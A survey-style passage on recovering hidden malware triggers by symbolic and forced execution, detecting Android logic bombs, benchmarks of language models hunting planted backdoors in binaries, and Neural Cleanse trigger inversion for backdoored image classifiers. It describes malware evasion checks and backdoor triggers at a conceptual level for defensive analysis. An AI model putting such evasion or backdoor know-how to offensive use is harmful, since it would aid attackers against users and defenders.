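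These are worked examples, and Botacin and Grégio give no success rate for a larger set of malware. They expect the approach to suit Windows better than Unix-like systems, where programs often check their surroundings by reading files. The generated functions show only which answers would get the sample past its checks. The analyst may still have to work out what state of a real computer would produce those answers.

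### Starting from a captured process

Security software that detects malware on an infected computer can save an image of the malware process's memory and registers. *Forecasting Malware Capabilities From Cyber Attack Memory Images* (Alrawi, Ike and colleagues, 2021) starts symbolic execution from this image. The image already contains the inputs that the malware has collected, including commands from a server that may since have gone offline. The method also works for malware that deletes its own file or never had one.

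Their tool, FORECAST, continues from the instruction where the process stopped. Values in the image stay concrete, while simulated library calls bring in new variables. FORECAST scores each path by how much it relies on the concrete values:

DC = 1 − (s₁/a₁ + s₂/a₂ + … + sₙ/aₙ) / n

Here DC is the degree of concreteness, n is the number of basic blocks on the path so far, aᵢ is the number of operations in block i, and sᵢ is the number of those that use symbolic values. If sᵢ/aᵢ is 1/3, 0, 4/5 and 1/4 for four blocks, DC is 0.65. FORECAST limits a loop if DC falls below 0.10 after ten blocks, and when there are too many paths it drops those with the lowest DC. Both rules are based on the assumption that malware is most likely to take actions for which it already has the data.

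On 50 samples, FORECAST identified 32 capabilities, such as stealing files or injecting code into another process, and lost 28 paths to path explosion. FORECAST is built on the general-purpose tool angr, which identified 11 capabilities and lost 521 paths on the same samples. Alrawi and colleagues ran FORECAST on images from 6,727 samples but checked the results by hand for only 14. For those, 45 of its 49 findings were correct, and it missed three capabilities.

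FORECAST also attaches a percentage to each capability, for example 57 per cent for code injection by a sample called Bokbot. Alrawi and colleagues checked whether these percentages put the capabilities in the right order, judging by how many branch conditions the malware still had to pass to reach each one. They didn't measure how often the malware went on to use them, so the 57 per cent is not a tested probability.

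A memory image is most informative if the trigger has already arrived. In a separate test, Alrawi and colleagues sent commands to two remote-control programs and captured their memory as soon as each command arrived. FORECAST found 40 of the 41 paths that those commands could lead to. A defender can use these paths to see what the program is about to do, but an image captured before the command arrived would not contain the command.

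### Testing the tools one obstacle at a time

When a tool fails on real malware, it is hard to tell which part of the program caused the failure. Xu and colleagues therefore wrote more than 60 small programs, each hiding a marked piece of code behind a particular obstacle. The programs cover 12 obstacles from the research literature. Nine of these, including parallel threads, decimal fractions and jumps to calculated addresses, can make the formula wrong or incomplete. The other three (loops, external functions and cryptographic functions) create too many paths.

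Angr solved 21 of the programs, KLEE solved nine and Triton three. Xu and colleagues checked the solutions by hand and found them all correct. Angr could handle a check in which the input selects an entry from an array, but not one with two levels of arrays. Triton didn't support atoi, the standard function for converting text to a number. Malware can depend on this kind of step. Blaster, for example, converts the date from text before testing it.

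The benchmark shows that a tool can fail on a program of a dozen lines for reasons unrelated to how narrow the trigger condition is. Angr's score doesn't mean that it would find a third of real triggers, because Xu and colleagues chose the obstacles for their difficulty, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often each one occurs in malware. The scores also describe the tools as they were in 2017.

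### Adding a language model

Symbolic execution is slow even when it works. Botacin and Grégio cite a study of 60,000 samples that took an average of 28 minutes per sample, or about 51 samples a day for a machine analyzing them one at a time.

Researchers have begun to use language models in symbolic execution. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), a survey, suggests that a model could pick out the parts of a program worth exploring, solve simple constraints or simplify harder ones for the solver, and stand in for the operating system. The main concern it raises is that a model's answers are probabilistic. *Hybrid Concolic Testing with Large Language Models for Guided Path Exploration* (2026) applies the first idea, using a model's analysis of the code to guide the search. One motivation is that when the solver times out, a tester has to abandon the path even if a solution exists.

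*NEUROTESTGEN* (2026) describes a system that divides program paths between a conventional solver and a language model. The solver handles paths with numerical conditions, while the language model, guided by a verifier, handles those whose conditions depend more on what the code means. The paper reports better accuracy in solving paths that existing tests had not covered. Cottontail, a system cited in *Symbolon* (2026), uses a language model to drive mixed execution for programs that need highly structured inputs.

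These systems generate tests for software, which is easier than analysing malware because developers rarely have a reason to hide branch conditions from testers. Someone who writes a logic bomb does have a reason, so good results on ordinary software are weak evidence that these systems can find hidden triggers.

A language model can also replace only part of what a solver does. The analyst can test a trigger value from the model by running the program on it, and a wrong value wastes one run. But if the model's answer is that no input can reach a path, no run can confirm this, and the analyst would still need a proof from a solver before ruling the path out.

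## Forcing branches without satisfying their conditions

When a constraint solver times out on the formula guarding a payload, forced execution can still reach the payload because it ignores the formula. The analysis tool sets the outcome of a branch directly, regardless of the values the program compared, and lets the program continue from there. To make the November worm attack, a tool only has to force the four date checks to succeed. It doesn't have to solve a formula or detect that the worm reads the clock.

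The tradeoff is that a forced run doesn't show which input leads to the payload. It produces a record of behaviour and a list of the branches that the tool forced. For the worm, an analyst could read the date from the four forced comparisons. If a program scrambles its input before testing it, the list may be little help. A forced run also doesn't prove that any input leads to the behaviour, because the path may be infeasible.

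### How X-Force chooses branches

*X-Force* (2014), by Peng, Deng and colleagues, applied forced execution to Windows programs without their source code. The tool needs no real input. It supplies random values when the program reads input, and random contents when the program opens a file that doesn't exist. X-Force determines the program's path by forcing branches, and uses these values only to keep it running.

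X-Force first runs the program without forcing anything and records every branch it reaches. If no run has taken the other side of a branch, X-Force schedules a new run that forces that side. Each new run repeats an earlier one with one more branch forced. The extra branch must come after those already forced, because changing an earlier branch could keep the program from reaching the later ones. X-Force also uses taint tracking to force only branches that depend on input, and it normally doesn't force branches in library code.

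Peng and colleagues call this linear search, because the number of runs grows in proportion to the size of the program. For a program with 40 independent branches, about 41 runs are enough to take both sides of each one. Linear search doesn't try every combination of branch outcomes, so it can miss behaviour that needs a particular combination. X-Force can also try all combinations, but Peng and colleagues recommend this only for a small part of a program.

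### Repairing pointers after a forced branch

A forced branch can take a program into code that relies on a step the program skipped. The program then usually crashes on an invalid pointer. Peng and colleagues first tried ending the run at each such error, but errors were too common. Skipping the faulty instruction didn't work either, because it led to errors in later instructions.

The X-Force paper illustrates its solution with a program that secretly redirects an internet domain name. The program creates a data structure only if its input meets a first condition, then fills in the structure if a second condition holds. Suppose the first condition fails, but X-Force makes the program take the branch for the second. The pointer p, which should contain the structure's address, still contains 0. The program passes a copy of p to a function. The function adds 4 to reach one field of the structure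 and tries to use memory address 4, which would normally crash the program.

X-Force instead allocates a new block of memory and corrects the failed address along with the pointers related to it. If it corrected only the failed address, p and its copy would still contain 0, and later accesses through them would fail. To find the related pointers, X-Force keeps a **linear set** for each pointer, which lists the places whose values came from one another by adding or subtracting. If the new block starts at address A, X-Force changes p and its copy to A, and changes the failed address from 4 to A + 4. The function then writes its data into the block, and later code can find the data through p.

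Programs often crashed at this point in the rewinding system of Moser and colleagues. X-Force prevents the crash by supplying memory, but the data in it may be invented. In the example, the program redirects a random domain name. Peng and colleagues argue that the name doesn't matter as long as the analysis reveals the redirection. That is reasonable for an analyst who wants to know what the program does, but a defender who wants to protect the affected domain also needs its name.

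Forced branches can also cause endless loops, so X-Force caps loops whose length depends on input and skips calls to functions that keep calling themselves. All this tracking is slow. On a set of ordinary benchmark programs, X-Force was on average 473 times slower than Pin, the monitoring tool it is built on.

### Commands that no server sent

The malware sample dg003.exe unpacks itself in two stages and then waits for commands from a server. Analysts had already reported on it after reading its code and running it. X-Force ran it 800 times in about five hours, and Peng and colleagues combined the results into a graph of 378 functions. They found six behaviours that the earlier report didn't mention, including rebooting the computer, removing the malware itself and deleting every file on the hard disk. X-Force skips calls that delete files, so it recorded the files' names without erasing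 them.

Taint tracking showed that the number selecting these behaviours came from data received over the network. Peng and colleagues suspect that earlier analysts missed the behaviours because the server had sent only some of its commands. The server was offline by the time X-Force ran the sample, so it could no longer send the rest.

The malware decodes each message with a private algorithm before testing the command number. Peng and colleagues judged that symbolic analysis could not feasibly work backwards through this algorithm to a valid message, although they don't report trying it on this sample. X-Force exposed the payload and showed that a network command triggers it, but did not produce a trigger value.

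Sometimes the missing condition is as ordinary as a saved password. Win32/PWSteal.F steals passwords saved in Internet Explorer and Firefox, but it first checks that there are any. Anubis, an automated sandbox, reported nothing suspicious. X-Force exposed the theft within 30 runs. Once analysts know what the sample looks for, they can save passwords on a test machine and confirm the behaviour in a normal run.

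### Filling memory before the run

Much of X-Force's overhead comes from monitoring memory accesses and updating linear sets. *PMP* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) avoids most of this work by preparing memory in advance. It reserves a region of memory starting at address 0, divides it into eight-byte slots, and fills each slot with the address of a random slot in the same region. If the program follows a pointer containing 0, or 0 plus a small offset, it lands in the region and finds another usable address there. PMP also fills uninitialised variables with addresses in this region.

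Filling the region with zeros would also prevent crashes, but every stray pointer would then point to address 0, and unrelated parts of the program would overwrite each other's data. Random addresses make this unlikely. A region of S bytes has S/8 slots, so two independently filled pointers contain the same address with probability 8/S, or about 1 in 524,000 for the 4-megabyte region that You et al. used. Random addresses don't help if the program itself sets two unrelated pointers to 0, since both then lead to the same slot.

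PMP ran 84 times faster than X-Force on the benchmark programs, completing 12.6 runs a second against 0.15. To test whether the tools mixed up data, Wei You and colleagues made them follow the exact paths that real inputs had taken through one of the programs. On the smallest input, X-Force reported 28 false links between instructions and missed 17 of the 1,847 real ones, while PMP made no errors. X-Force's repairs can therefore distort a run even on a feasible path.

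On malware the gap in speed was smaller, with PMP 9.8 times faster than X-Force. You and colleagues ran 400 Linux samples from 2016 to 2018 for five minutes each and counted distinct sequences of system calls, treating sequences that were more than 90 per cent similar as the same:

| Tool | How it runs the sample | Mean sequences per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Habo | Plain sandbox | 38.88 |
| Cuckoo | Plain sandbox | 41.65 |
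| Padawan | Sandbox with measures against evasion | 53.15 |
| Cuckoo++ | Cuckoo with a fast clock and hidden signs of a virtual machine | 53.28 |
| X-Force | Forced execution | 67.40 |
| PMP | Forced execution | 133.36 |

You et al. describe these sequences as malicious behaviours, but a system call can be harmless, and the researchers don't report checking how many of the sequences a real input could produce. The time limit also favours the faster tool, so X-Force might narrow the gap with more time.

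A variant of Mirai, a family of malware that infects internet-connected devices, shows why forcing helps. It exits if the computer started up only recently, as sandboxes usually have. It then looks for a start-up script to confirm that it is on a suitable machine. Cuckoo++ got past the first check by speeding up the clock but failed the second because the sandbox had no such script. PMP and X-Force forced execution past both checks and revealed that the malware adds itself to the start-up sequence.

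PMP uses X-Force's search strategies, and You and colleagues found a weakness in one of them, linear search. Suppose a program checks two arguments with the same routine, which exits if an argument is empty. The first run exits at the first argument. The second run forces that check to succeed, then exits at the second argument. Both sides of the routine's only branch have now run, so linear search doesn't force it again, and the code after the second check never runs. This happened in gcc, a large compiler, where PMP reached only 49 per cent of the instructions.

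### Behaviour that no input can produce

The main objection to forced execution is that it can report things a program would never do. If the worm had a second payload that required the day to be both 9 and later than 20, a forced run would make both checks succeed and report the payload as a real threat.

Peng and colleagues accept that X-Force can follow infeasible paths, but they give three reasons why this may not matter much. The first is that many security questions don't depend on the exact path. This is convincing for dg003.exe, because the malware contains the code for deleting every file whichever path leads to it. It is less convincing if the question is whether an attack can happen, or if the details of the attack come from random data.

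Their second reason is that X-Force forces very few branches. In a typical run, it forced about 2 of 1,291 branches in the compression program gzip and about 13 of 29,847 in the compiler gcc. Most of the forced branches checked for missing arguments, files or settings, which a real computer could well provide. However, these counts come from ordinary software, and a single contradictory branch is enough to make a path infeasible. Malware may also need more forcing. PMP forced 28 branches to get one bot past its server's identity checks. You and colleagues count longer lists of forced branches as an advantage because they reach deeper code, but each additional forced branch also adds a chance of contradiction.

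The third reason is that X-Force forces only branches that depend on input. It doesn't force a check that has the same result for every input, so it shouldn't enter code that such a check permanently blocks. But the worm's two day checks both depend on input and either could succeed on its own, and taint tracking can't detect that they contradict each other.

Peng and colleagues suspected that many forced paths are feasible, especially when the forced branches are largely unrelated. They proposed to measure this by collecting the path predicate for each forced path and giving it to a solver, but left this to future work. The same procedure could give an analyst a trigger value for a single sample, or rule out the forced path. For a sample like dg003.exe, the solver might well fail to return an answer. The analyst would then have a payload that is present in the code, but no proof that the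 path to it is feasible.

MalVerse is more conservative. It changes only the results of function calls, and the program still evaluates its own comparisons, so two checks on the same result can't contradict each other.

### Choosing which branch to force first

Malware can contain far more branches than a tool has time to force. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-path exploration guided by taint and probability against evasive malware*, assume that a hidden payload lies behind branches that rarely run. Their tool, Antitoxin, gives every block of code a score that rises when the block runs and falls with each round, and it favours branches that lead to low-scoring blocks. It also prioritises branches that depend on the date, location or language, because logic bombs often test these. For well-known checks, such as whether a debugger is present, Antitoxin gives the malware a false answer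 and doesn't explore the branch.

The results depend heavily on the sample. One downloader runs its payload only in September. Antitoxin reached the payload in one round by following the date, but took 11 rounds with scores alone. Linear search needed only seven because it starts from the last branch, which is near the date check in this sample, since the program exits as soon as that check fails.

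Scores helped much more with Furtim, a trojan that makes about 400 checks. The last check compares the maker of the graphics hardware with a list of virtual machines and a list of real devices. Linear search took 291 rounds to get past it, while Antitoxin took seven rounds in one analysis and four in another. Antitoxin succeeded both times by forcing a branch that tests whether a request to the graphics system worked, which made Furtim skip the comparison. The payload ran, but the analyst didn't learn which hardware Furtim accepts.

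Xu, Zhang and colleagues then labelled the hardware information and tried again. This took 12 rounds, but it led Antitoxin to the comparison with the list of real devices. An analyst can return a value from that list when Furtim requests the hardware information, instead of forcing the branch, so the slower search was more useful for recovering the trigger condition.

These figures come from a handful of samples, and Antitoxin's choices are partly random, so they don't establish how much time it would save in general. Date labels can also lead it to irrelevant branches. Windows programs often read the clock at start-up to create a security value, and in one test Antitoxin spent rounds on branches related to this.

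A language model could also choose which branch to force. In *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026), a model reads the record of a run that ended early and works backwards from the exit to the check that caused it. It then proposes a byte pattern that the sandbox can use to recognise and skip the check.

### Forced execution for scripts

Malicious JavaScript on a web page often tests for a particular browser or plug-in before attacking. *JSForce* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) adapts forced execution to such scripts. When a script refers to something that doesn't exist, JSForce creates a placeholder and chooses its type based on how the script uses it. For example, one script divides a missing value by 2 and uses the result as the starting point of a loop that fills memory in preparation for an attack. With a generic placeholder object, the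 division would give "not a number" and the loop would never run. JSForce turns the placeholder into a number because the script divides it, so the loop runs.

Hu and colleagues put JSForce inside jsunpack, an existing detector, without changing its detection rules. The number of files detected rose from 2,443 to 21,006 among 172,995 malicious web files, but only from 6,338 to 6,645 among 23,509 malicious PDF files. Much of the improvement came from choosing the right type for placeholders. On the newer web files, JSForce detected 20,649 with this feature and 8,677 without it.

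Forced execution could also make a harmless page look dangerous by running code that no visitor's browser would run. Hu and colleagues collected 47,592 files from popular websites as a harmless comparison set and reported no noticeable increase in false alarms. They don't give the number of false alarms, so it is hard to judge how well JSForce would work on ordinary web traffic, where most pages are harmless.

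*PyFEX* (2026) applied the method to Python malware. At each conditional branch, the original process takes the path the condition selects, while a copy takes the other path. Python malware often decodes more code as it runs, so PyFEX repeats the procedure on any new code.

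## Telling a malicious condition from an ordinary one

An analyst can recover a program's hidden condition exactly and still not know whether the program is malicious, because ordinary software also contains many conditions. *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps* (Samhi and Bartel, 2021) describes two Android apps that check the time. TrackMe, a harmless app, checks whether the user's trial period is over. The other, com.allen.mp, waits until a set period has passed and then sends details of the phone and its network to an attacker's server. The two checks look much alike but differ in the code they control.

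An app can contain hundreds or thousands of branches (Samhi, Li and colleagues, *Difuzer*, 2021), so an analyst needs a way to pick out the few worth reading.

### How TriggerScope judges a check

In *TriggerScope* (2016), Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues proposed judging a branch mainly by its condition and less by the code it guards. Their example is a navigation app for soldiers that requests the shortest route from a server up to 22 December 2016 and a long one after that date. A tool that looks for forbidden actions finds nothing wrong, because a navigation app is expected to use the network, but the check against a fixed date is suspicious.

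TriggerScope analyses an app without running it. It first has to recover what each check means, because compiling the app turns the date comparison into an instruction that only tests whether a number is zero. To do this, it uses symbolic execution to follow the current time, the phone's location and incoming text messages through the program, and records every operation on them. For the navigation app, this gives the expression "now after 22 December 2016". TriggerScope also numbers each reading of the clock, which helps it distinguish a fixed date from a timer that recurs every few seconds.

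Next, TriggerScope rebuilds the path predicate for each block of code. Let p be the date condition and q whatever must hold for the app to reach the date check. The request for a long route runs if p ∧ q holds, and the request for the shortest route runs if ¬p ∧ q holds (¬ means "not"). The code that displays the route comes after both, so its predicate (with ∨ for "or") is:

(p ∧ q) ∨ (¬p ∧ q) = q

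Because p ∨ ¬p is always true, the simplified condition does not include the date. Without this simplification, the tool would wrongly report that displaying the route depends on the date.

TriggerScope then decides whether the condition is suspicious. Fratantonio and colleagues were looking for narrow conditions, but they implemented simpler rules. The tool flags a comparison between the current time and a constant, a check that the phone's location is within fixed bounds, or a match between a text message and a fixed pattern. The navigation app's condition holds on every day after 22 December 2016, so it isn't narrow in the sense of matching few inputs, but the tool flags it because the date is written into the program.

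Finally, TriggerScope tests whether the condition controls a sensitive operation, meaning any Android function protected by a permission or any use of the file system. It also follows indirect links, such as when an app sets an "expired" flag after a certain date and another part of the app tests that flag before connecting to the internet. It discards comparisons with 0 or −1, which usually just check whether a value has been set.

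Fratantonio and colleagues selected 9,582 apps from the Google Play store that used the time, location or text messages. TriggerScope analysed 9,327 of them within an hour each and flagged 35, or 0.38 per cent. Most of the 35 seemed legitimate, including one that greets users when they arrive at Yamagata station in Japan. But two contained something like a backdoor. RemoteLock, which lets owners lock and unlock their phones by text message, would also unlock a phone for anyone who sent a long string written into its code. MyRemotePhone sent the phone's location to anyone who texted the right words. The researchers counted both as false alarms, so 0.38 per cent is, if anything, slightly too high as a false-alarm rate.

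TriggerScope also flagged all 14 malicious apps in the test. A team working for DARPA, the US military's research agency, had written 11 of them to resemble state-sponsored malware. The other three were real. One, Holy Colbert, sent spam to the phone's contacts on 21 May 2011. Another, RCSAndroid, was a surveillance program sold by HackingTeam. TriggerScope detected that RCSAndroid compares the sender and opening of each text message with stored values, and hides the message from the phone's owner if both match. An analyst would learn the form of the trigger condition from this, but would still need the stored values to write a message that meets it.

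There is less evidence on how often TriggerScope misses a trigger. Fratantonio and colleagues examined the 14 malicious apps, the apps that the last filter had discarded, and 20 others with no suspicious check, spending about ten minutes on each of the 20.

### A replication with far more alarms

Fratantonio and colleagues couldn't share their tool, so Samhi and Bartel wrote their own version, TSOpen, from the published description. The original list of benign apps had been lost, and they selected 11,338 new ones by the same criteria. The two tools gave very different results:

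| | TriggerScope | TSOpen |
|---|---|---|
| Benign apps analysed | 9,327 | 7,297 |
| Apps with a suspicious check | 462 | 4,824 |
| Apps where it guards a sensitive operation | 117 | 3,636 |
| Apps flagged after the last filter | 35 | 3,099 |

Samhi and Bartel report a false-positive rate of 27.3 per cent for TSOpen, which is 3,099 divided by the number of apps they selected. Dividing instead by the number of apps that TSOpen finished analysing gives 42 per cent.

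They first suspected TSOpen's list of 12,755 sensitive operations. They had to delete more than 90 per cent of the entries at random to match TriggerScope's rate, and TSOpen then missed 70 to 95 per cent of malicious apps. They counted every unflagged malicious app as a miss, even though some may contain no logic bomb. But the list can't explain the whole gap, because before using it TSOpen had already found a suspicious check in 66 per cent of the apps it analysed, compared with 5 per cent for TriggerScope.

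Shared libraries explain some of the rest. They contained 43.5 per cent of the triggers that TSOpen reported, and excluding well-known libraries reduced the number of flagged apps from 3,099 to 1,701. One library, card.io, keeps trying to open the phone's camera until a time limit runs out. TriggerScope was designed to distinguish such elapsed-time checks from checks against a fixed date, so the two tools may also classify time checks differently. Samhi and Bartel got down to 0.3 per cent by examining only code in the app's own package, but this leaves out more than 93 per cent of the code in some apps.

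Fratantonio and colleagues could not run TriggerScope on the new apps, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the apps rather than the tools. They read the replication and saw no significant problem with TSOpen's design. They also shared three of their malware samples, and TSOpen found the same triggers in all three, plus another in Holy Colbert. The replication therefore supports the claim that the method finds triggers, but casts serious doubt on its reported low rate of false alarms.

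Samhi and Bartel also ran TSOpen on a random sample of 508,122 apps, including malicious ones. It finished analysing 405,810 and flagged 99,651. They looked up the flagged apps on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many anti-virus scanners, and counted an app as a false alarm if no scanner detected it. This gave a false-alarm rate of 17.2 per cent. Scanners can miss a logic bomb, so some of those alarms may be correct. However, when they examined several hundred flagged apps by hand, they confirmed logic bombs in only 34.

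### Looking for unusual branches

A tool can learn what ordinary branches look like and flag those that differ, instead of applying fixed rules. *Dark Hazard*, the paper that introduced an earlier system called HSOMiner, had shown which features might help. It found that hidden operations tend to have little connection with the condition that guards them, and that the two sides of the branch behave very differently.

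Difuzer, the system by Samhi, Li and colleagues, uses both observations. It starts from 1,285 functions that return information about the phone or its surroundings, and uses taint tracking to find the branches that depend on them. It then describes each branch with nine numbers, such as how many sensitive functions the guarded code calls and whether that code uses the value the condition tested. One of the nine measures how much the two sides differ:

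J = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of sensitive functions called on each side. The fraction is the number of functions that both sides call, divided by the number that at least one side calls. If one side reads the location and uses the network while the other only uses the network, J is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. If the two sides share no sensitive functions, J is 1. A statistical model then picks out the branches that don't fit the 10,000 it was trained on, which came from apps that no VirusTotal scanner had flagged.

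Difuzer flagged 259 of 10,000 malicious apps for code outside shared libraries. Samhi and colleagues examined 102 of these by hand and found logic bombs in 30. They report 99 per cent precision for detecting "suspicious hidden sensitive operations", a broader category that includes harmless code. If only logic bombs count, 72 of the 102 were false alarms.

They also ran their reimplementation of TriggerScope on the same 102 apps, and it found only two of the 30 logic bombs. The comparison favours Difuzer because Difuzer had flagged those apps. In another 102 apps, flagged by the reimplementation, Difuzer found seven logic bombs and the reimplementation found five. The two tools had two in common, so each missed some that the other found.

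Difuzer also flagged 3.54 per cent of benign apps. It flagged 3.39 per cent of malicious apps with library code included and 2.59 per cent without it, so a flag from Difuzer is no evidence that an app is malicious. Samhi and colleagues intended the tool to show analysts where to look inside an app, and don't present it as a malware detector.

What counts as suspicious also depends on the app's purpose. A navigation app has good reason to read the phone's location, but a calculator doesn't. A follow-up paper, *Improving Logic Bomb Identification in Android Apps via Context Aware Anomaly Detection*, addresses this problem.

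### Code that chooses among payloads

Malware controlled from a server often decides which payload to run at one place in its code, as does dg003.exe, the sample that Peng and colleagues explored by forced execution. Park and colleagues (2021) look for such code, which they call a behaviour dispatcher.

TriggerScope and Difuzer assess branches one at a time, but an analyst can instead search for a dispatcher, which connects one input to several payloads. Symbolic or forced execution can then start at the dispatcher and try each payload in turn, without first exploring the rest of the program. Finding a dispatcher doesn't show that a program is malicious, because a web server also reads a request and selects a routine to handle it. The analyst still has to examine what the routines do.

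### Language models that read binaries

Unlike fixed rules, a language model can consider a condition's purpose as well as its form. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is enough to find a planted backdoor. They added simple backdoors to open-source network programs, including a web server and a remote-login server, and compiled the programs. The models received only the compiled program and free reverse-engineering tools such as Ghidra, which translates machine code into something closer to source code. In most tasks, a model had to give the address of the function containing the backdoor, so correctly guessing that a backdoor existed wasn't enough.

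Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 49 per cent, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 44 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 with 37 per cent. Across the models tested, 28 per cent of runs on clean programs produced a false report. In one of these, Gemini 3 Pro reported that a server would execute the text of a cache setting as a command, but the source code reads that setting as a number.

The misses show how hard it is to judge what a condition is for. Grabowski and colleagues modified dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses, so that it would run any command contained in a certain field of an incoming message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and recognized that it ran a command, but concluded that this was probably dnsmasq's normal script feature. It didn't check where the command came from, which is what taint tracking is designed to trace.

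Quesma's results page for this benchmark, BinaryAudit, is titled *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* and covers more models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also found 49 per cent of the backdoors, with false alarms on 17 per cent of clean programs. At its "xhigh" setting, GPT-5.2-Codex found 46 per cent with no false alarms, but without that setting it found only 9 per cent. A low score may therefore reflect how a model was run as much as what it can do. Claude Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, so newer models may score higher.

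The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it seems. The benchmark has 33 tasks, only some of which use clean programs, and Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.5* lists 99 runs for that model, an average of three per task. Even if a model raised no false alarms on 33 different clean programs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

Microsoft's Project Ire combines language models with reverse-engineering tools to classify files as malicious or benign, whether or not they contain a hidden trigger. *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (2025) reports a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.83 on public collections of Windows drivers, meaning that 98% of the files the system flagged were malicious and that it flagged 83% of the malicious files.

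A harder test used 4,000 files that Microsoft's automated systems could not classify. Precision was 0.89 and recall 0.26, according to ITPro's *Microsoft quietly launched an AI agent that can detect and reverse engineer*, so the system missed about three-quarters of the malware. TechRadar's *Microsoft's new AI security tool can spot malware early* reports a false-positive rate of 4 per cent. If that is the share of harmless files flagged, the three figures imply that more than half of the 4,000 files were malicious.

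### Why most alarms can be false

Malware is much rarer than that in an app store, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 app in 10,000 is malicious, and that a tool detects 90 per cent of malicious apps and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a store with a million apps:

- 100 apps are malicious, and the tool flags 90 of them.
- 999,900 apps are harmless, and the tool flags 9,999 of them.

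The tool raises 10,089 alarms, and only about 1 in 112 is true. Detecting every malicious app would raise that only to 1 in 101. Reducing false alarms helps far more. At TriggerScope's reported false-alarm rate of 0.38 per cent, 1 alarm in 43 would be true, and at 0.001 per cent, 9 in 10 would be. Grabowski and colleagues say that practical malware detection needs a rate below 0.001 per cent. A benchmark of 33 tasks is far too small to demonstrate a rate that low.

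If Project Ire performed as it did on the 4,000 difficult files, only about 1 in 1,540 of its alarms in this imaginary store would be true. It might well raise fewer false alarms on ordinary apps, but its precision of 0.89 would not carry over.

A recovered condition makes each alarm quicker to check. Samhi and Bartel examined 200 apps by hand and, starting from the condition that TSOpen reported, needed less than two minutes on average to locate malicious code. At two minutes each, the 10,089 alarms would still take about 336 hours. TSOpen would be far more useful on files that analysts already have good reason to suspect. If half of those files were malicious, about 99 in 100 alarms would be true.

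## Inverting triggers in image classifiers

The output of a backdoored image classifier changes gradually with its input, though the classifier has no branch for an analyst to solve or force. Brightening one pixel slightly shifts the probability of each class slightly, and an analyst can calculate the size and direction of that shift for every pixel at once. Trigger inversion can therefore start with a random pattern and adjust it step by step until the network outputs a chosen class. It requires the network's weights and some correctly labelled clean images, but no image that contains the trigger.

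### The smallest pattern that forces a class

Most later methods build on the one that Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). The analyst doesn't know which class is the target, so Neural Cleanse treats each class t as a suspect in turn. It looks for the mask m and pattern Δ that minimise

Σ L(f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t) + λ‖m‖₁

The sum runs over the clean images x, and the other symbols are:

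- Δ, the pattern, is an image of the same size as x that holds the trigger's colours.
- m, the mask, has one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. At 0 the original pixel stays, at 1 the pattern replaces it, and values in between mix the two.
- f gives the network's probability for each class when it sees the altered image.
- L, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability for class t. It is 0.01 if the network is 99 per cent sure of t, and 4.6 if it gives t only 1 per cent.
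- ‖m‖₁ is the sum of all the mask's values, so a solid patch of 4 × 4 pixels has a mask size of 16.
- λ sets how much a small mask counts against a successful one.

The first part of the formula favours a pattern that works on every image, and the second favours a small one. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the pattern still worked on more than 99 per cent of the clean images.

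A pattern that makes a clean traffic-sign network classify every sign as a speed limit usually needs many pixels, because it has to outweigh the features that identify stop signs, yield signs and all the others. If an attacker has trained the network to classify any sign with a small sticker as a speed limit, the sticker is already such a pattern. The smallest mask for the target class therefore can't be larger than the sticker, a limit that doesn't apply to the other classes.

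This argument assumes that the trigger is small, consists of the same pixels in every image, and works on images of any class, and that most classes are not targets. Each assumption can fail, and much of the later research tries to do without one or more of them.

### Finding the odd mask out

"Unusually small" needs a definition. Neural Cleanse compares each class's mask size s with the others:

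anomaly index = |s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median. If the sizes follow a normal distribution, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives an estimate of their standard deviation. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its anomaly index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Suppose the search on a ten-class network gives mask sizes of 92, 95, 97, 99, 100, 101, 103, 105, 108 and 20. The median is 99.5. The distances from it, sorted from smallest to largest, are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 7.5, 8.5 and 79.5. Their median, the MAD, is 4. The last class has an index of 79.5 / (1.4826 × 4), or about 13.4, and Neural Cleanse flags it. The next highest index is 1.4, for the class with a mask size of 108.

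The ordinary standard deviation would work badly here because the outlier inflates it. For these ten sizes it is 24.4, so the mask of 20 is just under three standard deviations below the mean, and even a mask of zero would be no more than three below.

According to Wang, Yao and colleagues, a class with an index above 2 has a more than 95 per cent probability of being an outlier. But this applies to one class at a time. If the ten mask sizes of a clean network followed a normal distribution, there would be roughly a one in five chance that at least one was small enough to be flagged.

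This didn't happen in tests on six backdoored networks, which recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, and a clean version of each. The backdoored networks all had an index above 3, and the clean ones all stayed below 2. Scanning takes longer when a network has more classes. A network that recognises 1,283 people took 5.2 hours to scan on one graphics processor. Stopping each search early and finishing it only for the most suspicious classes, plus a random sample for comparison, reduced this to 1.3 hours.

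### What the search recovers

The recovered pattern is often not the attacker's. Wang, Yao and colleagues compared the mask sizes of the two:

| Network | Attacker's trigger | Recovered pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, 2,622 people, square trigger | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, 2,622 people, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574.2 |

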